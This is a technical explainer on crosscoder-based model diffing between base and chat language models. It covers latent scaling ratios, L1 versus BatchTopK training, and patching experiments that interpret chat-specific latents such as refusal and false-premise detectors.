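$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2$$

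In the simplest version, which Dumas and colleagues describe, the targets are a model's activations. One fits β once to the base model's activations and once to the chat model's, then divides:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means that the base model's activations hardly extend along the latent's direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means that they extend as far as the chat model's.

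This is a linear regression with one coefficient and no intercept, so the best β has a closed form:

$$\beta_j = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

For a decoder vector of length 1, the dot product $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot\mathbf{y}_i$ is the distance that the target extends along the latent's direction. The formula weights each of these distances by the latent's activation. Take three inputs:

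| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| latent's activation | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| base model's extension along the direction | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| chat model's extension along the direction | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

The squared activations add up to 5. For the base model, the weighted sum is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, so β is 2.1 / 5 = 0.42. For the chat model, it is 0.9 + 4.2 = 5.1, so β is 5.1 / 5 = 1.02, and the ratio of the base β to the chat β is 0.41. Input 1 has no influence because the latent is inactive on it, even though both models have their largest components along the direction there.

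Both fits use the same activations and the same decoder vector, so the denominator of the closed form cancels in the ratio of the two multipliers. The ratio therefore does not depend on the chat decoder vector's length. This matters in an L1 crosscoder, where the penalty shortens the chat vector too.

Computing the sums takes one pass over the data. Minder and colleagues ran the test on 50 million tokens from the training set and estimate that it takes about six hours per crosscoder on one H100 GPU.

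They also give a simplified case that makes β easier to interpret. Suppose the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, its decoder vector has length 1, and the target either contains the concept with strength α or does not contain it at all. The closed form then reduces to

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present in the target} \mid \text{latent active})$$

If the base model has the concept with a strength of 0.8 on half of the inputs where the latent is active, β is 0.4. It is also 0.4 if the strength is 0.4 on all of those inputs. An intermediate ratio can therefore mean that the concept is weaker in the base model, rarer there, or both.

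### The error ratio and the reconstruction ratio

A ratio computed from the activations shows that the base model has the concept, but not which artifact hid it. Minder and colleagues therefore replace the activations with two other targets, the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. Complete shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the base model's reconstruction.

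For the *error ratio*, the target is the activation minus the contributions of all *other* latents and the learned constant. With $m$ again standing for either model, it is

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \mathbf{h}^{m}(x_i) - \mathbf{b}^{m} - \sum_{k\neq j} f_k(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_k^{m}$$

(Minder and colleagues print the constant with a plus sign, apparently because a pair of brackets is missing.) A chat-only latent with a base vector of zero contributes nothing to the base reconstruction, so its base target is just the base reconstruction error. Its chat target is the chat reconstruction error plus the latent's own contribution, so β for the chat model should be about 1. If the contribution were left out, a latent that reconstructs its concept perfectly would leave none of it in the chat error, and the ratio's denominator would be about zero.

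The *reconstruction ratio* uses the crosscoder's full reconstruction, $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{m}(x_i)$, as the target. The latent itself adds exactly 1 to β for the chat model. If the latent's base vector is zero, any trace of the direction in the base reconstruction must come from other latents or from the constant.

The base model's activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so the β fitted to the activation equals the β fitted to the reconstruction plus the β fitted to the error. Any component of the base activation along the chat direction must therefore appear in one or both of the two ratios.

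### Both artifacts worked through

In the earlier example of complete shrinkage, a concept had a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty reduced the latent's decoder lengths to 0.6 and 0. The base error contains the full 0.4. The chat target contains the full 1, which is the latent's own 0.6 plus the 0.4 that the penalty removed. Dividing each by the latent's contribution of 0.6 gives multipliers of 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for the base model and 1/0.6 = 1.67 for the chat model. The error ratio is therefore 0.4, which is the true ratio of the two strengths, whereas the decoder lengths gave a ratio of 0. No other latent carries the concept in the base reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.

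A crosscoder can split a concept with a strength of 1 in both models into a chat-only latent and a base-only twin, each with a decoder vector of length 1. The twin then fully reconstructs the concept for the base model, so the base error contains none of it and the error ratio is 0. The concept is as strong in the base reconstruction as in the chat reconstruction, so the reconstruction ratio is 1.

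In an L1 crosscoder, the penalty would shrink the twins as well. If it shrinks each from 1 to 0.6, the base error contains 0.4 of the concept, and the error ratio rises to 0.4. The reconstruction ratio stays at 1 because both reconstructions contain 0.6 of the concept.

| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Ratio from the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model lacks the concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
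| complete shrinkage, strengths 1 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| equal twins at full length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| equal twins, each shortened to 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| full-length twins, base model has the concept on 1,000 of the chat-only latent's 1,100 inputs | 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ordinary shared latent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are idealised values, since no other concept in the examples overlaps with the one under test.

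### The cut-offs

Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. They set a looser limit on the reconstruction ratio because they expect overlap with other latents to raise it above zero even for a truly chat-specific latent. They also compare both ratios with those of a sample of shared latents.

One interpretable latent in the Gemma L1 crosscoder does not meet this definition of chat-specific. It is active on sensitive topics that call for a balanced answer, and has an error ratio of 0.197 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.590, which is above the definition's limit of 0.5. Minder and colleagues still include it in a list of interpretable chat-specific latents, while noting that its ratios are not particularly low.

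A latent can also pass both tests when its concept is fairly strong in the base model. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model, where a chat-only latent fully reconstructs it, and 0.6 in the base model. If other latents reconstruct 0.45 of the base model's 0.6 and the remaining 0.15 stays in the error, the two ratios are 0.45 and 0.15, and the latent counts as chat-specific. Dumas and colleagues instead use a single ratio computed from the activations, which would be 0.6 here. Their limit of 0.3 would exclude the latent. Because the ratios vary continuously, no single cut-off is obviously right.

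### Checks on the method

To validate the ratios, Minder and colleagues compared them with how much each fit improved reconstruction. For every latent in the L1 crosscoder, they calculated the fraction by which the scaled latent reduced the mean squared error in each model, then divided the base model's fraction by the chat model's. This ratio correlated strongly with both the error ratio and the reconstruction ratio.

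This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the algebra of least squares nearly guarantees the correlation. The best fit reduces the total squared error by $\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}\|^2\sum_i f(x_i)^2$. If the original error is the squared length of the target, dividing one model's improvement by the other's gives

$$\nu^2 \cdot \frac{\sum_i \|\mathbf{y}_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\sum_i \|\mathbf{y}_i^{\text{base}}\|^2}$$

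For the reconstruction ratio, the second factor is the same for every latent if the sums run over the same inputs, so the improvement depends on ν alone. The comparison can reveal a mistake in the computation, but it can't show that a low ratio identifies a concept that matters to the chat model.

Two other results are more informative because they do not depend on the regression. In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents with the highest ratios were significantly less interpretable than the rest, as measured by automatically scoring a language model's explanations of them. Ranking the latents by ratio also identified those that did most to make the base model's activations produce the chat model's output, while ranking them by relative norm difference did not.

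A stricter limit on the relative norm difference does not reproduce the results of latent scaling. Minder and colleagues found that the 100 latents with the lowest error ratios in the L1 crosscoder were widely scattered when ranked by relative norm difference. One latent, which is active when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a user's request, has a relative norm difference of 0.903 and ranks 3,143rd of the 3,176 chat-only latents. It easily passes both latent scaling tests, with an error ratio of 0.05 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.30. A slightly higher limit on the relative norm difference would have removed it and kept many false latents.

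For some latents, β is negative for the base model, so the base model's target tends to point away from the latent's direction when the latent is active. Minder and colleagues discard these latents. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 46 when fitting the reconstruction and one when fitting the error, which is at most 1.5% of the chat-only latents. Most had low maximum activations and barely improved the fit, and the researchers suspect that complicated interactions between latents are responsible. Discarding them is cautious because a negative ratio is below any cut-off and would otherwise count as evidence that a latent is chat-specific.

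They report no negative values for the BatchTopK crosscoder, but 13 of the 15 interpretable latents they list from it have a negative error ratio. The most negative is −0.10 and most are within 0.05 of zero, so treating them all as zero is reasonable, but the rule for discarding latents can't have worked exactly as described.

### Overlapping and rotated directions

Latent scaling fits one latent at a time, so β also reflects anything else that adds to the target along that latent's direction. Suppose chat training adds a refusal concept that has strength 1 on harmful requests. Both models also have an older concept for harmful requests, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the refusal direction. If the older concept has strength 2, it adds 0.6 to both reconstructions along the refusal direction. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, even though the base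 model has no refusal concept. At strength 4, the ratio would be 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, and the refusal latent would fail the test.

The error ratio is less sensitive to this problem because its target excludes the contributions of other latents. If the crosscoder has a latent that fully reconstructs the older concept, the refusal latent's error ratio is still 0. This makes a stricter cut-off reasonable. But concepts that the crosscoder reconstructs badly or not at all remain at least partly in the error, and can affect this ratio too.

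The 15 interpretable latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder fit this account. Their error ratios are all close to zero, while their reconstruction ratios range from 0.06 to 0.43. The latent with the highest reconstruction ratio represents questions about the model's own experiences and emotions. The base model presumably represents emotions and questions in general, which could account for much of the 0.43. A weaker version of the same concept in the base model could also raise the ratio, and the ratio does not distinguish between the two explanations.

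Overlap can also lower the ratio. If another concept is present on the same inputs and points partly away from the latent's direction, it reduces the base model's projection onto that direction and can hide a concept that the base model has.

The test can also misclassify a concept as chat-specific if the two models represent it in different directions, because it measures the concept only along the chat decoder vector. If the base model represents the concept equally strongly but at an angle θ to that vector, the ratio falls to cos θ. A rotation of 26 degrees makes little difference, since the ratio is still 0.9. Beyond 60 degrees, a fully decoupled concept has a reconstruction ratio below 0.5 and an error ratio of 0, so the test classifies it as chat-specific. A concept that stays entirely in the base model's error is misclassified only if the angle exceeds about 78 degrees.

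The decoder vectors of shared latents suggest that rotations this large are uncommon between a base model and its chat version, but Claude 3 Sonnet had some. If a crosscoder split a concept that rotated this much into two exclusive latents, latent scaling could miss the split.

A direction in one model can't be expected to mean anything in an unrelated model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and uses the crosscoder's shared dictionary to translate a direction from one model into an analogous direction in the other. It tests the translation by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations. The translated vector should affect the second model's output in the same way as the original vector affects the first model's. The vectors came from a method that does not involve a crosscoder, and their successful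 transfer is evidence that the shared dictionary aligns the two models properly. The same translation would not by itself expose a false chat-only latent, because the dictionary gives that latent no base vector to translate into.

### A new concept or an old one in a new context

Even with no overlap and no rotation, a low ratio does not show that a concept is new. The test covers only inputs on which the latent is active, and the base model may use the concept on others. Suppose a concept is active in the base model on legal disclaimers, and chat training makes the same direction active when a user asks for medical advice. If the crosscoder learns a separate latent for the medical requests, both of its ratios will be 0 because the base model does not use the concept on those inputs, and they would also be 0 if the base model had never represented the concept.

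Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation. A crosscoder cannot distinguish new latents from existing ones whose activation pattern has shifted, and neither can latent scaling. The problem probably affects many latents, because earlier research they review suggests that fine-tuning mostly adjusts and reuses existing capabilities. They consider that research inconclusive, but it makes reuse a serious alternative explanation for any latent that passes the tests. The twins in their L1 crosscoder that were active on almost entirely different inputs are probably examples of reuse.

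The result also depends on how the dictionary divides the concept. Dumas and colleagues applied latent scaling to an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone, and point out that this makes reuse hard to detect. Suppose both models use a concept on 1,000 inputs, and the chat model also uses it on 500 new ones. The autoencoder may have a single latent active on all 1,500 inputs, with a ratio of 0.67, which would count as present in both models. A crosscoder may learn a separate latent for the 500 new inputs, with a ratio of 0, which would count as chat-specific even though the models are the same. A ratio describes one latent on the inputs where it is active, and does not establish whether the base model has the concept anywhere.

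Finding reuse requires examining the base model on inputs where the latent is *inactive*, such as Input 1 in the three-input example. Searching for twins does this indirectly, but it works only if the crosscoder has learned a matching latent for the base model's own use of the concept.

Another option is to steer the base model. *Delta-Crosscoder* selects the three latents with the most one-sided decoder lengths in each fine-tuned model, then adds and subtracts their directions in the base model's activations to find out whether a direction corresponds to a capability that the base model already has but does not normally express. If the base model then shows the fine-tuned behaviour, its later layers must already respond to that direction, so fine-tuning cannot have created the whole mechanism. But the concept would still be new if the base model never produces that direction on ordinary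 text, which is possible. A failure to change the behaviour is harder to interpret, because the added vector may have been too weak or too strong, or the base model may represent the concept in a different direction.

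## BatchTopK training and why it removes most false latents

Latent scaling finds false chat-only latents after a crosscoder has learned them. Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK so that the crosscoder would learn fewer of them. BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active and does not penalize the length of a decoder vector.

### From a limit per input to a limit per batch

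BatchTopK is a small change to the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the *k* strongest latents on every input. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that a fixed number is too rigid because some activations contain more concepts than others. Their autoencoder instead keeps the *n* × *k* strongest latent activations across a batch of *n* inputs. The average is still *k* per input, but any one input can have more or fewer. In one trained autoencoder, the number of active latents per input ranged from one to more than 80, and many of the lowest counts came from the special token that opens each text, which carries little information. With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK.

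*Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK and BatchTopK as optimisation under a constraint, in which a multiplier sets the penalty for each additional active latent. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. On an input with few concepts, TopK still has *k* places to fill, so the penalty for an extra latent is almost zero. A crosscoder trained with TopK could therefore split a shared concept on simple inputs with almost no penalty, which makes BatchTopK the better choice for avoiding latent decoupling.

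### The algorithm in a crosscoder

A training step of Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes every latent's activation $f_j(x_i)$ on every input in the batch, exactly as in the L1 crosscoder.
2. The crosscoder multiplies each activation by the sum of the latent's two decoder lengths:
$$v_j(x_i) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$
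3. It keeps the activations with the *n* × *k* largest values of $v$ and sets all others to zero.
4. The two decoders reconstruct the models' activations from the latents that remain, using $f_j$ and not $v_j$.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the two reconstruction errors plus a small auxiliary loss.

The multiplication in the second step stops a latent from gaining places by doubling its activation and halving its decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged. Here is a batch of two inputs with *k* = 2, so that four activations survive:

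| Latent | Sum of decoder lengths | Input 1: activation, $v$ | Input 2: activation, $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3, **6.0** | 0.5, 1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 4, **4.0** | 0, 0 |
| C | 1.5 | 2, **3.0** | 1, **1.5** |

BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, in bold, so three latents are active on the first input and one on the second. TopK would have kept two on each input, dropping latent C from the first, where its value is 3.0, and keeping latent A on the second, where its value is only 1.0.

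The auxiliary loss trains dead latents, which get no gradient from the reconstruction error because BatchTopK never selects them. It takes the dead latents with the largest activations, typically 512, and trains them to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. Its weight is usually 1/32, small enough that the main objective still dominates training.

If BatchTopK were still used after training, whether a latent is active on one text would depend on the other texts in the batch. The crosscoder therefore switches to a fixed threshold θ and keeps a latent whenever $v_j(x)$ is above it. Minder and colleagues set θ by averaging the smallest surviving value from each training batch. The example batch would contribute 1.5 to this average.

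This method still uses the sum of decoder lengths, but only in the ranking. Minder and colleagues also tried ranking by the joint length, which produced no more chat-specific latents than the sum did. The choice matters far more in an L1 crosscoder, where the length is part of the loss.

### Why a useful base vector survives

Consider again the concept with a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If a latent for it is among those kept, the loss for its decoder lengths is just

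$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.4-\ell_{\text{base}})^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\ell_{\text{chat}})^2$$

The best lengths are 0.4 and 1, which give the correct relative norm difference of 0.8, whereas a penalty of 0.4 gave 1.0. If the base model lacks the concept, the best base length is still zero, because any other length would add to the error. A latent can therefore be exclusive without a penalty.

A latent whose value of $v$ is too small is not selected, so it drops out of both reconstructions. The dictionary can therefore still miss a weak concept on a given input, but this does not make the concept look exclusive to the chat model.

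The absence of a penalty also has a consequence for latent scaling. When training has found the best base decoder vector for latent *j*, no change to that vector can reduce the squared error any further, which means that

$$\sum_i f_j(x_i)\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)-\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right) = 0$$

The base model's error, weighted by the latent's activation, then has nothing left in the latent's direction or in any other. The same is true of the chat model's error. Putting both results into the formula for the error ratio leaves

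$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|}\,\cos\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two decoder vectors. A chat-only latent has a base vector at most one fifth as long as its chat vector, so its error ratio cannot be above 0.2, which is also the cut-off for chat-specific latents. In a fully trained BatchTopK crosscoder, a chat-only latent thus passes the error test almost automatically. The result is only approximate in practice, since training stops short of the optimum and Minder and colleagues print their errors without the squares. In an L1 crosscoder it fails, because the penalty holds the decoder vectors away from their best lengths.

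### Why a split costs more than a shared latent

BatchTopK favors a shared latent over a split pair, whereas the L1 penalty is the same for both. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, and a split pair uses two where a shared latent would use one. In the earlier example of a concept with 1,000 common inputs, the split pair uses 1,000 extra activations that could have reduced the error elsewhere.

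The ranking works against the split as well. If every decoder vector has a length of 1 and the concept has a strength of 1, the shared latent's value is 2 and each exclusive latent's is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the shared latent would survive and both halves of the split would vanish. (The same preference can crowd out latents that truly belong to one model.)

The split can still free a dictionary entry when each model also uses the concept alone, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that dictionary capacity limits their argument. If entries are scarce, the crosscoder may do better with the split, despite the extra activations, because the freed entry can represent another concept.

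Whether the split helps depends on how often both models use the concept on the same input. If they shared only ten inputs instead of 1,000, the split would use ten extra places and still need one fewer dictionary entry. Any decoupling that remains under BatchTopK should therefore mostly involve concepts the models rarely use together, where the chat-only label is wrong on few of the latent's inputs. A larger dictionary should reduce this decoupling, at least if the encoder can detect when both models use the concept at once.

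### How far the norm score becomes trustworthy

Both arguments imply that a BatchTopK crosscoder's decoder lengths should be a better guide to what the base model represents. In the Gemma 2 2B pair, Minder and colleagues found that the relative norm difference had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. They report both correlations as positive, but a high relative norm difference should go with low ratios, so the figures are presumably the absolute values of negative correlations.

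The correlation for the error ratio is higher but less informative. Without a penalty, that ratio is nearly a function of the two decoder lengths, so a strong correlation mainly confirms that training worked as intended. The reconstruction ratio is a more independent check because it depends on what all the other latents contribute. Its correlation of 0.73 means that the norm score accounts for about half of the variation in that ratio. That makes the score useful for ranking latents, but latent scaling is still worth running on any single latent that matters.

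The reconstruction ratios also separate the groups more clearly. The ratios of chat-only and shared latents overlapped heavily in the L1 crosscoder but did not overlap in the BatchTopK crosscoder. As a rough indication of the L1 overlap, 17.7% of the chat-only latents in Kissane and colleagues' smaller L1 crosscoder fell within the range that contained the middle 95% of shared latents.

In the L1 crosscoder, chat-only latents that were active more often tended to have higher error ratios. The BatchTopK crosscoder did not show this pattern, which also points to the L1 penalty as the cause.

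No chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder has a base vector of zero. The most one-sided, which responds to false statements by the user, scores 0.953, and its base vector is about 9% as long as its chat vector. Small overlaps with other concepts probably give each base vector a little to reconstruct, and no penalty shrinks the vector to zero. The choice of 0.9 as the cut-off therefore matters more than it did in the L1 crosscoder, where many latents sat at the very end of the scale. Raising it to 0.95 would leave a single chat-only latent.

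### Training details

BatchTopK training is sensitive to initialisation. Minder and colleagues initialised the decoder as the transpose of the encoder. They gave the vectors an initial length of 0.05 in the Gemma L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK one, and describe this choice as crucial for convergence. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B pair, they had to reduce the initial length to 0.3.

They also started that crosscoder with *k* at 1,000 and lowered it to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. A high *k* early on lets more latents into the reconstruction, so more of them receive corrections before competition becomes severe. They recommend this to protect against dead latents.

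| Base and chat pair | Initial length (BatchTopK) | *k* | Variance explained, L1 | Variance explained, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.0 | 100 | 83.6% base, 84.9% chat | 88.1% base, 87.0% chat |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 100 | 76.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 1,000, then 200 | 76.6% | 81.5% |

The L1 crosscoders for the two Llama pairs had L0s of 110 and 201, slightly higher than their BatchTopK counterparts, but still explained about five percentage points less of the variance. BatchTopK therefore produced a cleaner dictionary without worsening reconstruction. However, the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because the Gemma crosscoders also differed in their initial lengths, and the BatchTopK ones had the auxiliary loss.

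### BatchTopK and JumpReLU in later work

Minder and colleagues recommend similar techniques for future work, and later work on model diffing has largely followed this advice. *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK, although its printed formula ranks the activations without multiplying them by the decoder lengths. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* uses it with *k* = 200, and first rescales the two models' activations to the same median length so that neither dominates the reconstruction. Researchers also use BatchTopK in crosscoders that follow concepts through a single model. For example, *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sets *k* to 20 for a small model trained on children's stories.

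The main alternative is JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any activation below it to zero. In the original version, a penalty on the number of active latents controls sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU on both of their test models. On Gemma 2 2B, however, JumpReLU degraded the language model's predictions less at all but the lowest *k*. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, attributes BatchTopK's popularity mainly to how much easier it is to train, and recommends Anthropic's revised JumpReLU training procedure.

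In theory, JumpReLU with its original penalty should also counter both artifacts. That penalty counts active latents and ignores decoder length, so it does not shrink the base vector, and it penalizes a split twice. But some researchers combine JumpReLU with a penalty that does include length. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of a single vision model, multiplies each activation by the joint length of the latent's decoder vectors and applies a function that levels off for large values. The penalty is what matters for model diffing, and the name of the activation function does not specify which penalty was used.

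In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of a model taken during its training, with a penalty designed to approximate L0. The penalty applies a function Ω to the product of each latent's activation and decoder length, then sums the results over all snapshots. If Ω(0) is zero, splitting a latent between two snapshots leaves this sum unchanged, as it did with L1. If Ω also rises steeply from zero, the penalty can erase a weak decoder vector, which would make a concept seem to emerge later in training than it did.

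Ge and colleagues treat decoder length as a direct measure of a concept's presence, and say that the penalty pushes it close to zero in snapshots without the concept. They checked the measure with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on the activations) and concluded that it was a reasonable proxy. Unlike latent scaling, this check does not test for the concept separately in the reconstruction and in the error. Nobody appears to have run latent scaling on a JumpReLU crosscoder, so JumpReLU's advantage over L1 in model diffing remains a prediction.

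## What the surviving chat latents do

Latent scaling can show that the base model lacks a latent's direction, but not that the latent affects what the chat model writes. Minder and colleagues tested for such effects in the Gemma 2 2B pair by adding latents to the base model's activations and measuring how much closer its output came to the chat model's. They also interpreted individual latents and used two of them to change the chat model's answers.

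### Patching latents into the base model's activations

For every token of a conversation, the researchers take the base model's activation at layer 13 and add the chat contributions of a chosen set of latents, *S*:

$$\mathbf{h}_S = \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j\in S} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They run the chat model's remaining layers on the result, which gives a probability for each possible next token. If *S* contains the latents that matter, these probabilities should be close to the unmodified chat model's.

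The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If $p_S(t)$ is the probability of token *t* after patching and $p_{\text{chat}}(t)$ is its probability in the chat model, then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_t p_S(t)\,\ln\frac{p_S(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the chat model gives them 90% and 10%. A patched model that gives them 50% each has a divergence of 0.51, while one that gives them 80% and 20% has a divergence of 0.04.

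The printed formula does not subtract the latent's base contribution. But Minder and colleagues also state that patching in all latents gives the chat reconstruction plus the base model's error, which is true only if one subtracts the base contributions. Dumas and colleagues include this subtraction in their description of the experiment. The subtraction makes little difference for a chat-only latent, whose base vector is short, but it matters for a shared latent, because the patch would otherwise add a concept that is already there.

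The test data were 512 conversations, with user requests from an existing dataset and responses written by the Gemma chat model. The researchers averaged the divergence over full responses and also over the second to tenth tokens of each. They skipped the first token because a later comparison, which uses the chat model's own activations at the template tokens, would reproduce that token almost perfectly.

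With no latents added, the divergence was about 1.05 on those nine tokens and 0.28 over full responses. This agrees with earlier research cited in the paper, which found that fine-tuning changes the start of a response most. The divergence of 1.05 is well below the 1.69 between the complete base and chat models because the patched model already has the chat model's later layers. The crosscoder can therefore account only for the difference already present at layer 13.

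### Which latents close the gap

The L1 crosscoder has 3,176 chat-only latents, but the BatchTopK crosscoder has only 134. To get groups of equal size, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm differences. They then split each group into higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of 1,588 latents each.

| Latents patched in | Reduction in divergence, full responses | Reduction, nine early tokens |
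|---|---|---|
| all latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| BatchTopK, half with higher norm scores | 18% | 50% |
| BatchTopK, half with lower norm scores | 5% | 6% |
| L1, half with higher norm scores | 15% | 29% |
| L1, half with lower norm scores | 14% | 41% |

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the higher half by relative norm difference makes up about 2% of the dictionary but has almost two thirds of the effect of all the latents together on the early tokens. The lower half has the same number of latents and almost no effect. The relative norm difference is therefore a useful guide to which latents matter.

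In the L1 crosscoder, decoder lengths do not identify the useful chat latents. The two halves ranked by decoder length did equally well over full responses, and the lower half did better on the early tokens. The researchers then ranked the same latents by latent scaling, adding each latent's rank on the error ratio to its rank on the reconstruction ratio. The half with the lowest combined ranks came close to the best BatchTopK half on the early tokens, so the L1 dictionary does contain useful chat latents.

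Latent decoupling is one reason a false latent can do harm here. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in both models, and the crosscoder has split it into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. The base activation already contains the concept, so adding the chat-only latent raises its strength to 2 and moves the activation away from the chat model's. If the patch includes all latents, it also removes the base-only latent's contribution, which brings the strength back to 1. This may be why the two crosscoders do equally well when all their latents are used, even though the L1 crosscoder mislabels so many of them.

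Complete shrinkage does not cause the same problem. In the earlier example, where the concept had strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the latent's chat vector had shrunk to 0.6. Adding this to the base model's 0.4 gives the chat model's strength of 1. A shrunken latent can therefore score well in the patching test even though the base model also has its concept, because the test measures whether a difference between the models affects the output, and a difference in strength can affect it as much as a new concept.

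The 50% reduction is also not due to the chat-only latents alone, since the half that achieved it includes more than 1,400 latents below the chat-only cut-off. In a narrower test, Dumas and colleagues patched in only latents whose ratio, computed from the activations, was below 0.3 or 0.6, and the crosscoder's latents recovered roughly 10% to 20% of the gap.

Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment for the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS conversations and found the same pattern with much narrower confidence intervals. Other models wrote the responses in that dataset, so the text was less typical of Gemma's output.

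### How much the reconstruction error contains

The latents miss a large part of the difference between the models. To measure this part, Minder and colleagues combined the *base* model's reconstruction with the *chat* model's reconstruction error. This patch keeps only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

Over full responses, the error closed slightly more of the gap than all the latents together in both crosscoders. Dumas and colleagues report about 60% for both the error and the latents. On the early tokens, the latents did much better, reducing the gap by 78%, compared with 52% for the L1 crosscoder's error and 45% for the BatchTopK crosscoder's.

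The two shares can add up to more than 100% because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If the latents and the error each supplied half of the same change, either one alone would halve the remaining difference and so reduce the divergence by about 75%. The 60% figures therefore show that the error contains much of the change in behaviour, but they aren't fractions of that change. Interpreting all the chat-only latents would explain much of how the chat model begins its answers, but much less of how it continues them.

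### What individual latents represent

To interpret a latent, the researchers read texts from five levels of its activation, weakest to strongest, and guessed which concept it represents. They then wrote short prompts to test the guess. The examples below are from the BatchTopK crosscoder and show the latent's highest activation on each prompt.

| Latent | Concept | Prompt and activation | Contrasting prompt and activation |
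|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions | How to build a bomb? 75.8 | I really don't like French people. 0 |
| 20384 | stereotypes about groups | Why are men so evil? 53.5 | How to build a bomb? 0 |
| 14350 | false statements by the user | The Eiffel Tower is in Texas. 48.0 | The Eiffel Tower is in Paris. 0 |
| 2138 | the model's own feelings and experiences | When were you scared? 57.1 | When are people scared? 15.7 |
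| 6583 | information the model cannot access | What is the current gold price? 52.4 | What determines the current gold price? 0 |
| 4622 | requests for detail | Give me a detailed recipe of an apple cake. 82.2 | Give me a one sentence recipe of an apple cake. 0 |

Some of the latents related to refusal respond to narrow kinds of sensitive content. Latent 70149 is active on the question about bombs and inactive on the remarks about men and French people, while latent 20384 shows the reverse. (Minder and colleagues' summary table describes latent 20384 as detecting requests for harmful instructions, but the test prompts strongly suggest that this is an error, apparently caused by two swapped rows.) Latent 7736 responds to sensitive content more generally. It is active on all three prompts and on a question about whether sex should hurt, with a strength between 42 and 65.

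Latent 38009 is active after the model has refused. Its activation reaches 44.8 after the model declines to insult Swiss people and 29.1 after the model refuses to say where Paris is. Because the Paris question is harmless, the latent must be tracking the refusal itself and not just harmful content.

Others concern what kind of answer a request needs. Latent 58070 is active when the user has left out necessary information, and different latents mark jokes, requests to rewrite a text and the requested length of an answer. Latent 10925 reaches 100.6 when the user asks for a summary of a passage but only 16.7 when the user asks for a critique of it. Most of the named latents represent something about the request or the model's role in the conversation, and few represent facts about the world. This makes sense for latents that matter most at the start of a response.

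Some of these concepts also appeared among the L1 latents with low ratios. One such latent is active on questions beyond the model's knowledge or abilities, and another on questions about Gemma and requests for its opinions. Two crosscoders trained with different sparsity methods learned these concepts, so they are unlikely to be accidents of one training run.

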